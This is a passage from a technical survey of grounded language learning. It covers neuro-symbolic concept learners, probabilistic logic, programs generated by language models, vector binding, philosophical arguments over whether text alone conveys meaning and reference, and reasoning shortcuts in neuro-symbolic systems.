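Rounding during training would remove the information that the system learns from. Suppose that early in training the left-hand cube scores only 0.4 for Cube. With rounding, the program would count zero cubes even after a slight improvement to the vector for Cube, so the error could not be used to work out which way to move the vector. With soft masks, the last filter gives that cube 0.4, and the count is 0.51. Raising its Cube score by 0.01 raises the count by 0.01, toward the correct answer of 1. The chain rule then gives the changes to v_Cube and the shape network that would raise the score. The system can therefore learn something about cubes without being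 told which object is a cube.

The signal is crude, though, because Filter passes on only the smaller of two scores. For the right-hand cube, the correction therefore reaches Left instead of Cube. Since the count is too low, training also wrongly raises that cube's score for being left of the sphere. Only training on other questions and scenes can undo this error.

### Learning from questions and answers

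Mao and colleagues trained the system on 5,000 images with 20 questions each. Gradients reach the concept vectors but not the parser, because the choice between Filter and Relate is discrete, so the parser learns from rewards. The system samples a program and runs it, and if the answer is right, that program becomes more probable for similar questions. At one stage the researchers also ran every possible program on a scene and kept those that gave the right answer.

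A wrong program can give the right answer by luck. For example, "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may pick out the same object in a particular scene. Mao and colleagues therefore weighted each successful program by the probability the parser had given it. Over many scenes, a wrong program eventually fails and its probability falls. It is harder to rule out cases where the program is right but the concepts stand for the wrong things.

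Both halves of the system start out knowing nothing, and each needs the other in order to learn. The researchers dealt with this by means of a curriculum:

1. The first lesson used short questions about single objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?", on scenes with few objects.
2. The second lesson introduced relations, with the object concepts frozen.
3. The third lesson used the full range of questions, at first with the perception networks frozen.

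Over the full course of training, the scenes grew from 3 objects to 10. Without this gradual increase, perception stayed at about chance, even on the easiest questions. When question difficulty did not increase gradually, the joint training of parser and perception did not converge.

The concept "left" was still harder to learn than colours and shapes. In the original CLEVR questions, a filter always followed the relation, as in "the cube left of the sphere". If the scene has only one cube, a system can answer such a question while ignoring "left". Mao and colleagues added questions that only ask how many objects are left of something. The contrastive models described earlier had the same trouble with "left".

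The system learned what words mean "without explicit supervision", the phrase used in the paper's abstract. It worked out which objects the word "red" describes, although nobody had labelled any object as red. But the detector had learned from 4,000 scenes with boxes drawn around the objects, and people had written the operations and the list of concept words.

### A general form for concepts

The same scheme covers more than static pictures. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, define a concept as a triple:

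c = ⟨parameters, program, neural networks⟩

The parameters are the things the concept applies to, the program specifies how it combines with other concepts, and the neural part connects it to the senses or to movement. For "orange" and "left of" the triples are:

orange = ⟨{x}, filter(x, ORANGE), {ORANGE}⟩

left-of = ⟨{x, y}, relate(x, y, LEFT-OF), {LEFT-OF}⟩

The words in capitals are learned vectors. A verb needs a more elaborate program, with a precondition that must hold before the action, a postcondition that should hold after it, and a controller, a learned component that produces the movements:

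put-left-of = ⟨{x, y}, {pre: holding(x), post: left-of(x, y), controller: PUT-LEFT-OF}, {PUT-LEFT-OF}⟩

A neuro-symbolic system can translate "Put the orange object left of the bottle" into orange(x), bottle(y) and put-left-of(x, y). From the action's precondition, a planner can infer that the robot must pick the object up first. The postcondition contains the same left-of concept that the system uses to answer questions about pictures, so it could learn "left" from images and use it to check whether its arm has put the object in the right place. In imitation learning, by contrast, a model learns "left" as a cue for predicting the demonstrator's movements.

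Every concept also has a type, such as "takes an object and returns a score", which prevents meaningless combinations. Neural module networks, an earlier design, used a separate network for each operation, including logical operations such as comparison, and trained them all together. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, note that the modules often failed to do the jobs their names suggested. In the concept scheme, the networks only recognise things, and fixed code does the filtering and counting.

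The drawback is that someone has to write the operations, and often the list of concepts too. Most such systems also handle only relations between two objects, so a concept like "maze", which involves many, is difficult. Researchers have built separate systems for pictures, 3D scenes and robots, and these systems share little, although a phrase like "close to" presumably has a common core in all of them.

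### Other divisions of labour

Other designs draw the line between learning and writing elsewhere:

| Design | What the system learns | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | concept vectors, parser | operations, list of concept words |
| Probabilistic logic | networks that recognise the concepts | the rules |
| Programs from a language model | usually nothing new, since all the models come pretrained | a list of available functions, sometimes example programs |
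| Grammar | a meaning for each word | the rules for combining words |
| Vector binding | vectors for words and roles | sometimes the binding operation, sometimes nothing |

People also use the term "neuro-symbolic" for systems in which a neural network generates mathematical proofs and a program checks them, but these systems are more relevant to whether reasoning is correct than to what words mean.

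#### Rules with probabilities

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, started from a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and let neural networks supply some of those probabilities. Their standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The program has two lines. One declares that a network reads an image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and the other states the rule:

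addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z is the sum of N1 and N2. Each training example contains the two images and the total, but not the individual digits.

Suppose the images show 0 and 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6. The total is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the correct total in the training example is 1, training should raise this probability. Adding 0.01 to the probability that the first image is a 0 raises it by 0.006, while adding 0.01 to the probability that the first image is a 1 raises it by only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the first image three times as strongly towards 0 as towards 1. A network that confused 0 with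 1 would also get the right total here, so other sums, such as 0 + 0, are needed to reveal the mistake.

DeepProbLog treats its scores as real probabilities, while the Concept Learner's operations only approximate them. In another of the paper's examples, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). If the two are independent, the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The Concept Learner's Union would take the larger figure, 0.2. Exact calculation has to cover every combination of facts, and the number of combinations grows quickly, so DeepProbLog first compiles the logic into a more compact network of sums and products.

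The rule can also be changed without retraining the network. Once the network can read digits, a different rule lets the system add multi-digit numbers. The program can include unknown quantities, such as the share of training examples with wrong totals, which the system learns while it learns to read digits.

#### Programs written by a language model

In the designs so far, people fix the vocabulary or the rules in advance. Large language models removed much of that work because they can translate English into code. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) did no training of its own. It gave GPT-3 a few instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by a new instruction, and GPT-3 wrote the new program without access to the picture. An interpreter then ran the program line by line, calling 20 modules that included object detectors, CLIP and simple arithmetic.

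Surís and colleagues went further and had a model write ordinary Python. They gave it a description of the functions it could use, such as one that finds all objects matching a noun. For the question of how many muffins each child can have "for it to be fair", the generated program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. With 8 muffins and 2 children it returns 4. For "Drink with zero alcohol", the program locates the drinks, has a vision model name each one, and has a text-only model use what it learned from written text to answer whether a drink of that name contains alcohol.

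Some words get their meaning from code instead of a network. To find the car on the left, a ViperGPT program sorts the cars by horizontal position and takes the first. This avoids the trouble contrastive models have with "left", but it works only when "left" is relative to the image. A cup on a waiter's left may be on the right of the image if the waiter is facing the camera.

These programs also make a firm decision at every step. If the detector misses one muffin, the program divides 7 by 2, rounds down and returns 3, with no sign that anything went wrong. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, criticise the earlier systems on this ground and return to soft scores. Their system draws a red box around an object, puts a question such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?" to a vision-language model, and turns the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" (the logits) into a number:

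score = e^logit(Yes) / (e^logit(Yes) + e^logit(No))

The generated program combines these numbers with operations much like the Concept Learner's, plus several that CLEVR questions did not need. "Not" subtracts a score from 1. "Every" takes the lowest score over all the objects, and "if" takes the larger of the consequence's score and 1 minus the condition's score.

A neuro-symbolic system can test "Every cup is red" by scoring each object. In an invented example, a red cup scores 0.9 for "cup" and 0.8 for "red", so "if it is a cup, it is red" scores 0.8 for that object. The same statement scores 0.9 for a white plate, which scores 0.1 for "cup" and 0.2 for "red", because the plate is hardly a cup. The whole sentence takes the lowest score, 0.8, so it is probably true. Word classifiers could not handle "not" or "every", but here each takes one line of code. Gradients can also pass through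 most of the operations, so the system can be tuned to a new kind of image.

The concepts now come from the vision-language model, so the program inherits any errors the model makes about "blue" or "behind". Explicit structure in these systems improves how meanings combine, but it doesn't connect individual words to the world any better than the vision model already did.

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) starts from pictures rather than a question to translate. The task is to find the rule that separates one group of pictures from another, for instance six of each. A vision-language model proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, such as "birthday cake", "candles" and "blow". A search then builds programs from these symbols and a fixed set of operations, and keeps the program that sorts the most pictures correctly. In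 the paper's example, a vision-language model on its own proposed "contains candle or candles", which also fits one of the pictures it should exclude. A program requiring both candles and a birthday cake correctly excludes that picture. The search checks every candidate rule against every picture, whereas a model that simply states a rule can do so without checking it.

More recent work keeps and improves programs instead of writing a new one for each input. *VisualCoding* (2026) refines one program for a family of tasks by running it on labelled examples, then freezes it for reuse.

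#### Grammars

The Concept Learner's parser can in principle turn any question into any program, and it has to learn from rewards which one is right. A grammar narrows the choice. In *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), each word has an entry with two parts, a grammatical type and a small program. For "shiny" they are:

type: objset/objset

program: λx. filter(x, SHINY)

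The type of "shiny" specifies that the word takes a set of objects on its right and returns a set of objects. Its program takes a set x and keeps the shiny members, using the learned vector SHINY. In "shiny cube", the set on the right is the cubes, so the phrase means the shiny cubes. A few general rules combine words this way in every sentence, and nearly everything else is specified in the entries for the words.

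The system learns those entries from images, questions and answers. It starts with a list of possible types and programs for each word and gradually shifts weight to the ones that lead to right answers. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. In one test domain each word had 178 candidates, so a five-word sentence had more than 100 billion combinations. To reduce this number, the system merges partial readings. If two readings of "the green object" each pick out objects in the scene, it replaces them with a single reading whose mask is a weighted average of theirs. Merging assumes that each word has a single meaning, which is true of the CLEVR questions used only because the researchers removed the exceptions. When the system filters, it multiplies scores, as word classifiers do, instead of taking the smaller one, so a correction reaches both scores.

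At the other extreme, *Construction grammar and procedural semantics for human-interpretable grounded language processing* (De Vos, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a hand-written grammar and learns only the concepts. In each round of training, a tutor program names a feature that singles out one object in a scene, a learner program points to an object, and the tutor reveals the right one. After 1,000 rounds, the learner's entry for "cube" consisted of two typical values, six sides and eight corners. People can read exactly how the system defines a cube, but only because the learner receives measurements such as the number of corners instead of raw pictures.

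The word "left" was also a problem, because the learner associated it with the left part of the scene, whereas "left of the red cube" depends on where the cube is. The researchers fixed this by changing the operation that relates objects, so that the line between left and right ran through the cube instead of the middle of the picture. The meaning of "left" was therefore partly in the learned concept and partly in code.

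#### Binding symbols inside a vector

The last approach stores the structure in the vectors themselves instead of in a separate program. Simply adding word vectors loses the information about which words belong together, a problem that *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) calls the superposition catastrophe.

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, avoid it by giving each item a role. A word's vector f (the filler) and the vector r for its position in the sentence (the role) combine into a grid of numbers, f ⊗ r, in which every entry of f multiplies every entry of r. The sentence is the sum of these grids:

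S = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …

Suppose cup = (2, 1) and plate = (1, 3), and there are two roles, the thing located = (1, 0) and the landmark = (0, 1). Leaving the relation itself aside, the grid for "The cup is left of the plate" has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the grid for "The plate is left of the cup" has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Simply adding the vectors for cup and plate would give (3, 4) for both sentences. Multiplying the first grid by (1, 0), the vector for the thing located, gives back (2, 1), the cup. Zhang and McCoy (2026) state in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that, in general, recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

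The grids get large, since a word vector of 300 numbers and a role vector of 50 make a grid of 15,000. Vector symbolic architectures include more compact methods. Circular convolution, for example, combines two vectors into one vector of the same length. The word vector recovered from it is only a noisy approximation of the original, so the system has to look up the nearest stored vector.

Binding can also give the wrong similarities, an objection from cognitive science that Lewis (2024) discusses in *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics*. If "fluffy" is a role and "cat" its filler, then "fluffy cat" and "fluffy dog" are exactly as similar as "cat" and "dog", though most people think fluffiness makes the animals more alike. Treating "fluffy" as a filler in an adjective role fixes this by raising the similarity, for example from 0.5 to 0.75. But then "bright light" and "bright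 student" also become more alike than "light" and "student".

Lewis prefers to represent an adjective as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms the noun's vector. In her example, the matrix for "pet" moves "fish" towards "goldfish" by replacing life in the sea with life in a house, but barely changes "cat". She chose the numbers by hand for illustration and suggests learning them from labelled images.

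Ordinary neural networks may already do something like this. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, as an approximate form of binding and unbinding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the broader idea on seven language models. They fitted a tensor product formula to a model's internal vectors and replaced those vectors with the formula's output, and the model behaved almost as before. They could also edit the encoded structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

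Such an edit is stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows that the model uses the structure. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as a subject when the fitting data had the word only in other roles. The evidence is weaker for ordinary prose, because Zhang and McCoy used only sentences of the form "the … will … the …" and specified the roles themselves. Their formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent whole sentences, compared with over 60% for language models.

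If the result holds more widely, a text-only model can already have much of the structure that other designs add by hand. That would help with composition but not with reference, because binding "cup" to a role doesn't change whatever connection the vector for "cup" has to cups.

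## Can meaning be learned from text alone? The theoretical arguments

A text-only model can learn how "cup" relates to "mug", "drink" and "spill", and it can identify the subject of a sentence. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to learning what "cup" means. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), natural language processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could gain a nontrivial understanding of language.

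The dispute conflates two questions. The question of structure is whether text carries enough information for a model to work out that orange lies between red and yellow. The question of reference is whether the model's word "orange" is about orange things. A model could have structure without reference, much as a street plan with no names shows how a town's streets connect but not which town it is.

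### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands but is good at statistics, taps the cable. After listening for a while, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker meets an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to offer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

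The argument behind the octopus story rests on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They call the observable side of language (marks, sounds, bytes) its form, and define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to achieve. The intent concerns something outside language, as when someone says "Open the window" because they want a window open. Text supplies the e's without the i's, so by this definition it does not contain meaning. The definition doesn't settle whether a learner could *infer* the i's from enough e's, and Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make a negative answer plausible.

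The bear example has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. Text-only models give sensible advice about bears, having read far more about them than two castaways would write. The example mostly tests structure. Another version of the test, which *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) takes from the same paper, tests reference and is harder to dismiss. Suppose the octopus suddenly has to determine which object is a coconut. Its skill with the word "coconut" won't help, because nothing in the messages connected the word to any object.

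### What a learner can work out from equivalences

Bender and Koller also considered a learner that reads computer code and must work out what the programs do. One reply was that code contains tests, such as "assert x == 3", and programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so the text reveals some of the meaning. Sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" do the same in ordinary prose. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from such clues.

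Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. After finitely many questions, the learner must give every expression a representation. A second procedure, with no access to the oracle, must then be able to determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. This learner has a much easier task than one that only reads, since real text contains answers only to the questions its writers happened to address.

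The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In a language of sums, for example, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string that the oracle equates with it. "2+6" doesn't match "0", "1" or "2", but eventually matches "8", and so does "5+3". The two expressions get the same representation, which is correct in every context because their values never change. Even in this case, the learner finds out which expressions are equal without learning what they refer to, so it doesn't need to know that "2+6" or "5+3" has anything to do with eight objects.

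The learner can fail if an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues use programs of this form:

```
def leq(): return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program contains a particular number in place of n. M has one fixed value throughout the language, possibly infinity, but no program reveals it. The learner must work out when leq() means the same as True, which is whenever n is below M. Suppose it asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the oracle answers "the same" each time. M may be infinite, so that the two expressions always match, or it may be 1,000,001, so that they stop matching at n = 1,000,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M just above the largest n would produce the same answers as an infinite M. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English counterpart that begins "There is a number" and then calls some other number "less than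 it", without specifying what "it" is.

The proof requires the learner to be correct for every n, with no upper limit. The paper notes that if n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Its authors also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. The result has a more basic limitation for the debate about grounding, because letting the learner run the programs would not help. Each run reveals only whether one n is below M, which the oracle's answer already reveals. The theorem concerns what finite evidence can settle when meanings shift with context, and it gives no reason to think that perception would settle more.

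### What a single sentence leaves out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, reach a similar conclusion with information theory, and they test it on real models. A speaker intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. A listener who has only the words is left with some uncertainty about M, measured in bits, and it has two parts:

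H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context, which is small in ordinary conversation. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. If there are K possible meanings, then the probability p of recovering the right one from any representation of the words obeys

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For example, if the words leave four meanings equally likely, H(M | U) is 2 bits and the largest p that satisfies the formula is 0.25, the same as guessing. More training text can't raise it, because the missing information isn't in the words.

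Mandarin offers a natural test because its speakers often drop pronouns. "Have chewing gum?" may be about you or about her, and the situation normally makes clear which. Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which were missing a pronoun, and trained a small network to recover the pronoun from a model's internal state. A simple rule (use the pronoun if there is one, otherwise guess "I") is right 85% of the time, and the theoretical maximum is about 93%. Three text-only models and three vision-language models all stayed below that maximum, and none did considerably better than the rule.

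The bound applies to anyone who receives only the words, including a Mandarin speaker reading a single subtitle in isolation. The vision-language models had learned from images but could not see the programme while interpreting the subtitles. Earlier dialogue is also part of the context, and a text-only model could have read it if the experiment had supplied it. The result is therefore a strong argument for giving a system the context of an utterance, but a much weaker one against learning from text.

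### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object to the premise that meaning requires reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no objects to point to, yet people reason with both. Even concrete words seem to depend on something other than their referents. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so knowing the term can't consist of knowing a list of its referents. People know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

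According to conceptual role theory in philosophy, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about f = m·a, which relates the two to each other and to acceleration, are still meaningful. A language model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has acquired part of the conceptual role of "stamp".

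Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could reveal such roles because human concepts produced it. A learner may be able to work backwards from text to those concepts, as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also point out that the geometry of a dynamical system with several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one changing quantity. Text may likewise be a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts. The analogy shows that intuitions about what is unrecoverable can be wrong, but it doesn't show that text is enough, which Piantadosi and Hill treat as an empirical question.

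They also accept more of the octopus argument than their title suggests. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant only to some words, and they agree that the octopus lacks other aspects, such as what a coconut looks like. Not knowing what something looks like matters little for "treaty", but appearance is most of what there is to know about "red".

### Colours and directions from text

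Colour is a convenient test of what text conveys, because researchers have good maps of how colours look to people. In the CIELAB coordinate system, the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared the arrangement of colours in CIELAB with the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models and found a significant correspondence, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) describes the two arrangements as isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, but a footnote in the 2021 paper calls complete isomorphism "rather unlikely", because colour words do more than name colours and perception is only one influence on how people use them.

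Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022) tested whether a text-only model could link colour words to RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, after seeing a few examples. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the prompt paired names with codes from one part of the spectrum, such as "orange" with [255, 165, 0]. The model then had to name codes from another part, and the right name was among its three best answers 36% of the time. A companion experiment showed the model what "left" meant in a small grid written out as text, then tested whether it could use "right". Small models struggled with both tasks, and only the largest, a version of GPT-3, showed clear signs of generalising.

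The web is full of colour tables, so the model might have memorised the codes. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which paired every name with a wrong code but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. Accuracy was again 36%. Memorised pairs would have been useless in the rotated version, so this is good evidence that the model had learned how the colours relate to one another.

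The same control also bears on reference. The model learned the false assignment as readily as the true one, so in this experiment the examples in the prompt tied "orange" to a particular code. The model had learned the arrangement of the colours from text, but a person supplied the link between the words and the codes. The study used models far weaker than today's, most of the answers were wrong, and the "world" consisted of numbers and text grids. A model that can match the word "orange" to an RGB code may still need something else to connect the word to actual oranges.

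### Whether text and vision models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extend the claim about structure from colour to everything. They regard images and text as two projections of one underlying reality. They argue that a model has to capture more of that reality as it gets better at predicting either one, so models trained on different kinds of data should end up with similar representations. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows.

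Huh and colleagues tested this on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a text-only model did the same for each caption. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. If a photograph of a cup and its caption have three neighbours in common, the pair scores 0.3. If the two models arranged everything identically, the average score would be 1. They found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models.

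Follow-up work has narrowed the claim by showing that some of the agreement comes from how it is measured. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another using a different similarity measure, CKA, which compares the overall shape of two representations. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so networks of similar design are alike before they have learned anything. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models also get higher scores by chance, because their vectors have more dimensions and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between agreement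 and a language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA but stayed near 0.85 on shared neighbours. The models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the nearest-neighbour test, which originally used only 1,024 pairs. The ten nearest neighbours of a car in such a small collection may be anything with wheels, so two models can easily agree on them. With millions of pictures, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for agreement between text and vision fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement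 between text and vision held steady when the test compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. So the two kinds of model group things similarly at a coarse level but arrange the details differently. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

They also found that the rising trend levels off for recent language models when the models are judged by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and general knowledge was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality matters more than length.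 But this study also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so it supports the trend only for coarse structure and does not resolve the disagreement over details.

One of its comparisons is especially useful for separating structure from reference. Agreement was higher between vision and text models trained separately than between the image and text halves of CLIP. CLIP can pick the right caption for a photograph, but the separately trained models need a fitted mapping between them to do so, so the agreement score doesn't measure the ability to connect a caption to its picture.

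Such a mapping can be simple. Huh and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a single linear transformation was enough to connect a vision model to a language model for captioning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further by intervening in a model. For each word, the paper finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. One rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely aligned the vectors of different models. When a word's vector from a text-only model was rotated and added to one region of a picture inside a vision-language model, the model reported a different object in that region and nowhere else. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the transferred vector changed the model's output. Still, vision-language models also learn from text, so some of the match may come from both models having trained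 on the same web text.

Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging to. Huh and colleagues think it is the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measured alignment.

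### How a text-only model's words might refer

If structure doesn't settle reference, the history of words does, according to Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They draw on externalism, the view in philosophy of language that a word refers to a thing because its use goes back to that thing, regardless of what the speaker knows or has seen. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano never met him and know little about him, but they refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A language model learns from that community's writing, so its uses of "Peano" may have the right history too, even if the model has no access to that history.

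One could reply that a library's books also have the right ancestry, yet nobody thinks the library refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore this comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and argue that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from the human text behind them. The hard case, which they call the novel reference problem, is a model that invents a name for something new, because the name has no earlier use to inherit its meaning from. One solution is to grant that models have something like intentions of their own.

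Coelho Mollo and Millière require more for reference than words inherited from earlier speakers. On the theories they draw on, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and if the state's history, such as evolution or training, favoured it for that reason. Training a model to predict text favours whatever people wrote, true or false. But chatbots are usually also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters mark down the claim that Canberra is in New Zealand, the city's actual location has helped to shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some text-only models can meet the conditions for reference.

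They add that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that learns to match pictures with captions learns which pictures and words occur together, which is distributional semantics across two kinds of input. By their standard, that leaves out the part of the history that matters. This conflicts with the intuition behind grounded language learning only if reference is the goal. Pictures may still improve a model's structure or let it find an object such as a cup.

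The weak point of grounding through human feedback is that raters often can't check an answer and may reward one that merely sounds right. The feedback also covers a tiny share of what a model can talk about, so even if it grounded "Canberra", it would leave many rarer names ungrounded unless the effect spread to them.

### What experiments can settle

Experiments can settle how much structure text carries. Results so far suggest that it carries a good deal of the coarse structure and less of the detail. A sharper version of Patel and Pavlick's test would use photographs in place of number codes. Researchers would freeze a text-only model, use labelled examples to connect its words to pictures, and count how many examples it needs. They would compare it with a copy whose word vectors had been shuffled. If the model has already learned the order of the colours from text, it should need only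 a few examples to place the rest, while the shuffled copy should need one for almost every word.

The experiments in this section don't settle whether a text-only model's words refer to things. An experiment can show whether a system picks out the right cup, but a text-only model can't attempt that without a camera and some way of mapping images to words, and its failure wouldn't count against the idea that its words inherit their reference. Bender and Koller could accept all these results, as could Mandelkern and Linzen, because they disagree about what reference requires. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the same point about similarity scores. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night. Measuring what the state varies with can't determine whether it stands for horses or for horses-or-dark-cows, since it varies with both. Philosophers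 call this the disjunction problem.

Data can help determine whether a language model's words refer to things in the world only if a theory of reference specifies a measurable condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière come closest to specifying one. One could compare a model before and after training on human feedback and check whether its internal states follow the facts more closely on the topics where raters enforced accuracy. A positive result would support their account of how training connects a model to the world, but anyone who holds that reference requires perception could still reject the condition.

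## When a system obeys its rules but its concepts mean the wrong thing

The disjunction problem arises in practice in neuro-symbolic systems. An engineer writes a rule containing the symbol RedLight, intending it to mean red lights, and a neural network learns when to apply it. If the network also applies it to pedestrians, the symbol stands for "red light or pedestrian". This is a mistake because the engineer decided in advance what the symbol should mean, but the mistake may never affect the system's answers.

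*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives right answers that comply with its rules but its concepts stand for the wrong things. The paper treats this as a form of Harnad's grounding problem. A system can tell horses from cows well enough for its task without identifying which ones are the horses.

### One rule, 27 ways to obey it

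The main example is a simplified self-driving car. A network takes a dashcam picture and predicts whether Pedestrian and RedLight are true. A fixed rule then makes the car stop if either is true and go otherwise. The training data gives the right action for each picture but doesn't label the pedestrians or the lights, because such labels are expensive.

Suppose the network learns to report a red light, and no pedestrian, whenever it sees either one:

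| On the road | Intended concepts | Shortcut concepts | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | neither | neither | go |
| red light | RedLight | RedLight | stop |
| pedestrian | Pedestrian | RedLight | stop |
| both | both | RedLight | stop |

The car acts correctly in all four situations, so the training loss is as low as it can get, and more pictures won't help. But the concepts can cause errors when someone reuses them. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine installing the same network in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian is on the road during an emergency, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

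The original rule allows 26 such mistakes. The two concepts have four true combinations, and a network could report any of the four for each, which makes 4^4 = 256 possible mappings. The empty road must map to "neither", or the car would stop for nothing. Each of the other three situations can map to any of the three combinations that mean stop. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that get every action right. One of them is the correct mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

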